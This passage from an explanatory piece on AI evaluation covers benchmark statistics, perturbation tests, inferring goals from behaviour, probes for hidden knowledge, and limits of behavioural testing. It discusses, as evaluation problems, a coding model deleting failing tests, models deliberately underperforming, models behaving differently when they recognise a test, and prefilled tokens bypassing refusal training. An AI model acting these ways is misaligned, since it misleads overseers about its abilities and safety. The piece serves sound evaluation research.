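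The first failing makes disputes like the one over ARC-AGI-3 hard to resolve. People can decide whether a model may keep its earlier reasoning if the benchmark is for "solving unfamiliar games with only self-chosen notes", but not if it is just for "reasoning". Similarly, METR can decide whether to count a stolen answer if it is measuring "the rate of success within the stated rules" rather than "programming ability". A precise definition lets people check whether the test fits the claim, though it can't make a harness neutral or repair a faulty test.

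The lack of statistical testing makes small differences between models hard to interpret. On a test of 500 independent questions, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A second model that scores 82 per cent on a separate sample of the same size may be no better. Asking both models the same questions usually gives a more precise comparison, but only if the testers analyse the results question by question. Even then, the standard error measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and a different prompt or harness could change the scores by much more.

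Khanbayov and colleagues take two further requirements from this literature. A test should distinguish the ability it is meant to measure from similar ones, such as knowledge of a subject from the ability to follow an answer format. Testers should also compare each score with that of a system that lacks the ability, since such a system may score well above zero. When a test measures whether a model uses some part of its input, testers should compare the model's score with a blind baseline, the best score a system can get while ignoring that part.

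## What can behaviour alone establish about what a model knows or pursues?

A tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can check whether the model uses some part of its input by changing that part and watching the answer. Khanbayov and colleagues derived how many such changes a tester needs for the systems mentioned at the start, which report an object's speed from a video. In their formula, the report is a product of powers of the distance in pixels (x₁), the length that each pixel stands for according to the ruler (x₂) and the stated frame rate (x₃):

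report = κ · x₁^θ₁ · x₂^θ₂ · x₃^θ₃

Correct measurement requires all three exponents to be 1. If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the report changes by some ratio r. The constant κ and the original inputs cancel, so

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

Each test therefore gives one linear equation in three unknown exponents. The logarithms of a test's multipliers form a vector, and the tests determine all the exponents only if their vectors span all three dimensions. So n inputs require at least n tests. A larger change to the same input doesn't count as a new test, because it only multiplies both sides of an existing equation by a constant.

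Khanbayov and colleagues use three tests. They relabel the ruler, enlarge the whole picture, or change the stated frame rate. Doubling the size of the picture doubles the movement in pixels but halves the length per pixel, so the correct speed stays the same. Four systems would respond to a doubling as follows:

| System | Exponents | Ruler labels doubled | Picture doubled | Frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
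| Measures correctly | 1, 1, 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1, 0, 1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 1, 1, 0 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Always gives the same number | 0, 0, 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Enlarging the picture can't distinguish a system that measures correctly from one that always gives the same answer. The ruler test can, but a system that ignores the frame rate still passes both tests. A single test can still be enough for a narrower question. The ruler test alone determines θ₂, which shows whether a system of this form uses the ruler.

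The ratio r is independent of the starting values only under the product form. If a system instead reported x + 10, doubling x would multiply the report by 1.09 when x starts at 1 and by 1.91 when x starts at 100. An average ratio would then depend partly on which examples the tester chose.

### What would a model score without looking?

The experiment used videos of droplets falling past a ruler with marks 1.59 mm apart. The models had to report the speed and the distance between the marks. A third of the trials used half the true scale, a third used the true scale and a third used double. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the scale used, so the accepted ranges were roughly 0.71 to 0.87, 1.43 to 1.75 and 2.86 to 3.49 mm.

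These ranges don't overlap, so any given answer is right under at most one of the three scales. A system that ignores the ruler can therefore average at most one-third accuracy, even if it varies its answers at random. Calculating this blind baseline doesn't require running the model or assuming the product form, but it does require assuming that nothing else in the input reveals which scale applies. The baseline also depends on the mix of trials, and would be one half if half of them used the true scale.

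Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B got none of 243 answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 of 240. They mostly answered 0.5 or 1 mm, round numbers that were wrong under every scale. (The researchers had mistaken the marks for millimetres in an earlier version of the work.) When a prompt told the models to ignore the video and always report the ruler's true spacing, all three scored exactly one third, far higher than when they tried to read the ruler. A tester who compared that score with zero could have mistaken it for partial success at reading the ruler.

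Only Qwen2.5-VL was tested with all three perturbations. Halving the ruler's scale multiplied its estimated speed by 0.79 on average, and doubling the scale multiplied it by 0.81. These changes imply exponents of 0.33 and −0.31 respectively. No single exponent fits both, so the theorem doesn't cover this model. Its answer was 1.5 metres per second in 214 of 243 trials, so "nearly constant" is a fair description of its answers to the ruler test, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The data also come from only 27 clips with one ruler.

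### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Behaviour alone also does not establish a system's goal. Suppose a coding model can respond to a failed test by fixing the program or deleting the test, and it always deletes the test. Its goal may be to get rid of the failure, or it may be to produce working code, and the model chooses badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this ambiguity for people, but their argument applies to any agent. They split behaviour into a reward, which gives a value to each action, and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. The planner is thus an unknown output channel for the reward. All of these pairs fit the coding model:

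| Planner | Reward for fixing the program | Reward for deleting the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Deletes the test whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Overvalues deletion by 2, then chooses the higher total | 1 | 0 |

Every possible reward fits the observed behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even when the investigator knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

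When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, along with a planner that maximises it. This uninformative pair is therefore among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it also adds very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

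A realistic account would probably be longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments for this last step and call it a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

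Assumptions about the planner can narrow the set. If an agent always chooses optimally, its behaviour across enough different environments determines its reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. In the coding example, a tester could keep the failure report in place after the model deletes the test. If the model wants to get rid of the report and plans well, it should stop deleting tests, whereas a model acting from a fixed habit would keep deleting them. If the tester instead made deletion impossible and the model then fixed the program reliably, inability to fix it would be a poor explanation for why the model had deleted the test. Powers's test for the controlled variable uses disturbances in a similar way.

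Changing the environment can't rule out a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward, because the same behaviour would maximise the reward with its sign reversed. Rejecting that planner takes an assumption, though few people would dispute it. A common but more questionable assumption is that an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how consistently the agent follows it. If the coding model deletes the test 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in reward between deleting and keeping it is about 2, but the data don't determine β and the difference separately. If the model systematically overvalues deletion, the error will also be counted as a preference.

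Some researchers have inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works only if they assume roughly the right form of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share assumptions of this kind. Their result rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with modest, explicit assumptions.

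### Facts that don't appear in the answers

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters express with what a probe could read from their internal states. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and used another language model to grade the answers.

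They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher score. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from the probe. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probability of generating each answer ranked only 3 of 8 pairs correctly and the probability of "True" ranked 5, but the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

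On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40 per cent higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

One objection is that such knowledge may already be visible in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher 96 per cent of the time. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89 per cent of the time. The model in effect had an extremely lenient threshold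 for answering yes, and moving that threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits was less than 1 percentage point.

This is a good reason not to compare a probe only with a model's final answers. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues also tested logical verification, not recall of facts. Their warning that simple features of an answer's wording can match a probe's performance is more relevant to *Inside-Out*.

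A probe may also detect something about the question that has little to do with the particular model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' states often did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, probes on the model's own states did about 5 per cent better for facts and no better for mathematics. Question difficulty can't explain a correct ranking of answers to the same question, so this objection applies only partly to Gekhman and colleagues. Repeating their ranking with another model's states would show how much of the knowledge is specific to the model.

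Testers can also find unexpressed knowledge without a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if, in at least one of two tasks, the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

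The definitions could create much of this gap. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each task, with or without the passage, and its results on different tasks are independent. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99 per cent of the time, but all four only 66 per cent of the time. Tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Questions that reverse the order of the original text provide stronger evidence, for instance by giving the venue and asking which band first played there. Models answered these less well than direct questions, but when given several options, they recognised the right answer equally well for both kinds of question.

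Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens made accuracy worse, and the models could also solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning, without the cue. These results suggest that the models were not just using the information in the token to guess. Much of the knowledge that a model seems to lack can therefore appear in its behaviour when the question is asked in another form.

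### Refusals, filters and signs of a test

The outputs of a deployed product can differ even more from the model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Sok and colleagues cite earlier work in which supplying the first few tokens of a compliant reply bypassed this training. Products may also have external filters that block some requests or replies. If a filter replaces both a correct reply and a useless one with the same message, the user can't tell which the model produced.

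Suppose a product answers 30 out of 100 problems correctly and 10 incorrectly, and refuses or blocks the other 60, for a score of 30 per cent. If the wrong answers reflect real inability, the underlying model could solve anything from 30 to 90 per cent of the problems. Assuming that it would do as well on the other 60 as on the 40 it answered gives 75 per cent, but refusals tend to concentrate on particular topics, so that assumption may well be false. The 30 per cent score accurately measures how many of these problems the product solves for its users, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do if the developer removed the filter or someone else obtained the weights.

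A model may also deliberately underperform. Dingeto (2026) notes in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that outputs alone can't show whether the model is hiding an answer or doesn't have one.

If a model responds differently when it recognises a test, its output channel depends on context, and the test results describe a different channel from the one the public uses. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 100 ordinary requests but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises all 3,000 of a tester's requests as tests, the tester sees no harmful replies. If it fails to recognise a tenth of them, the tester should expect about three.

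Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. A difference in behaviour shows that the setting matters, although not necessarily because the model recognised a test. If the behaviour is the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both settings as tests, or neither. Gurnee and colleagues could check for recognition because they had access to the model's internal states, which a tester who sees only the outputs does not have.

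### Can a test show that something is absent?

Several researchers have concluded that behavioural tests can't prove that a model lacks a capability or property, and Khanbayov and colleagues summarise three of their arguments. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can't put an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because failing to find one isn't evidence that it is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model that conceals a property produces the same record as one that never had it. Srivastava (2026) proves an impossibility result for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context. The perturbation theorem adds a case that needs no hidden context, because a model that ignores an input by accident and one trained to ignore it both have an exponent of zero.

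Tests can show that a model has an ability. If it solves a new problem without cheating or guessing, it can solve that problem with that prompt and software. A blind baseline helps testers allow for guessing. Success is less clear evidence of the process behind it. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) accepts that behavioural evidence is indispensable but argues that it can't establish that a system reasons or understands. He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who pointed out that a sufficiently large table of inputs and replies could imitate an intelligent person.

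Practical limits on size weaken the lookup-table example. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real model can store a separate reply to each, so success on enough unpredictable inputs rules out a pure lookup table. Many methods of calculation remain possible, including some that would fail on other inputs.

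Tests can also establish an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If 3,000 requests produce no harmful replies, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the requests are a random sample of real use and the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Even then, a product that handles a million requests a day could produce nearly 1,000 harmful replies.

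A failed search can be useful evidence that a model lacks an ability, so Barnett and Thiergart's claim is too strong if it means that such a search is never evidence of absence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some ability, and the test would find it 80 per cent of the time if it were there. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 17 per cent. The size of that drop depends on the test's 80 per cent detection rate.

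Testers therefore need positive controls, which are systems that have the ability and should pass. The droplet experiment lacked a convincing one. A simulated system passed only because its answers were correct by construction. Even when Khanbayov and colleagues gave the scale as text, so that the models didn't have to read the ruler, no model produced the pattern expected of a system that measures correctly. Reading the ruler evidently wasn't the only difficulty, but the experiment still hasn't shown that it would detect a real model that uses the scale.

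Even with a good positive control, a detection rate measured on one set of models applies to a new model only if the ability is as easy to detect in the new model. A tester can't assume this about a model that may be concealing the ability.
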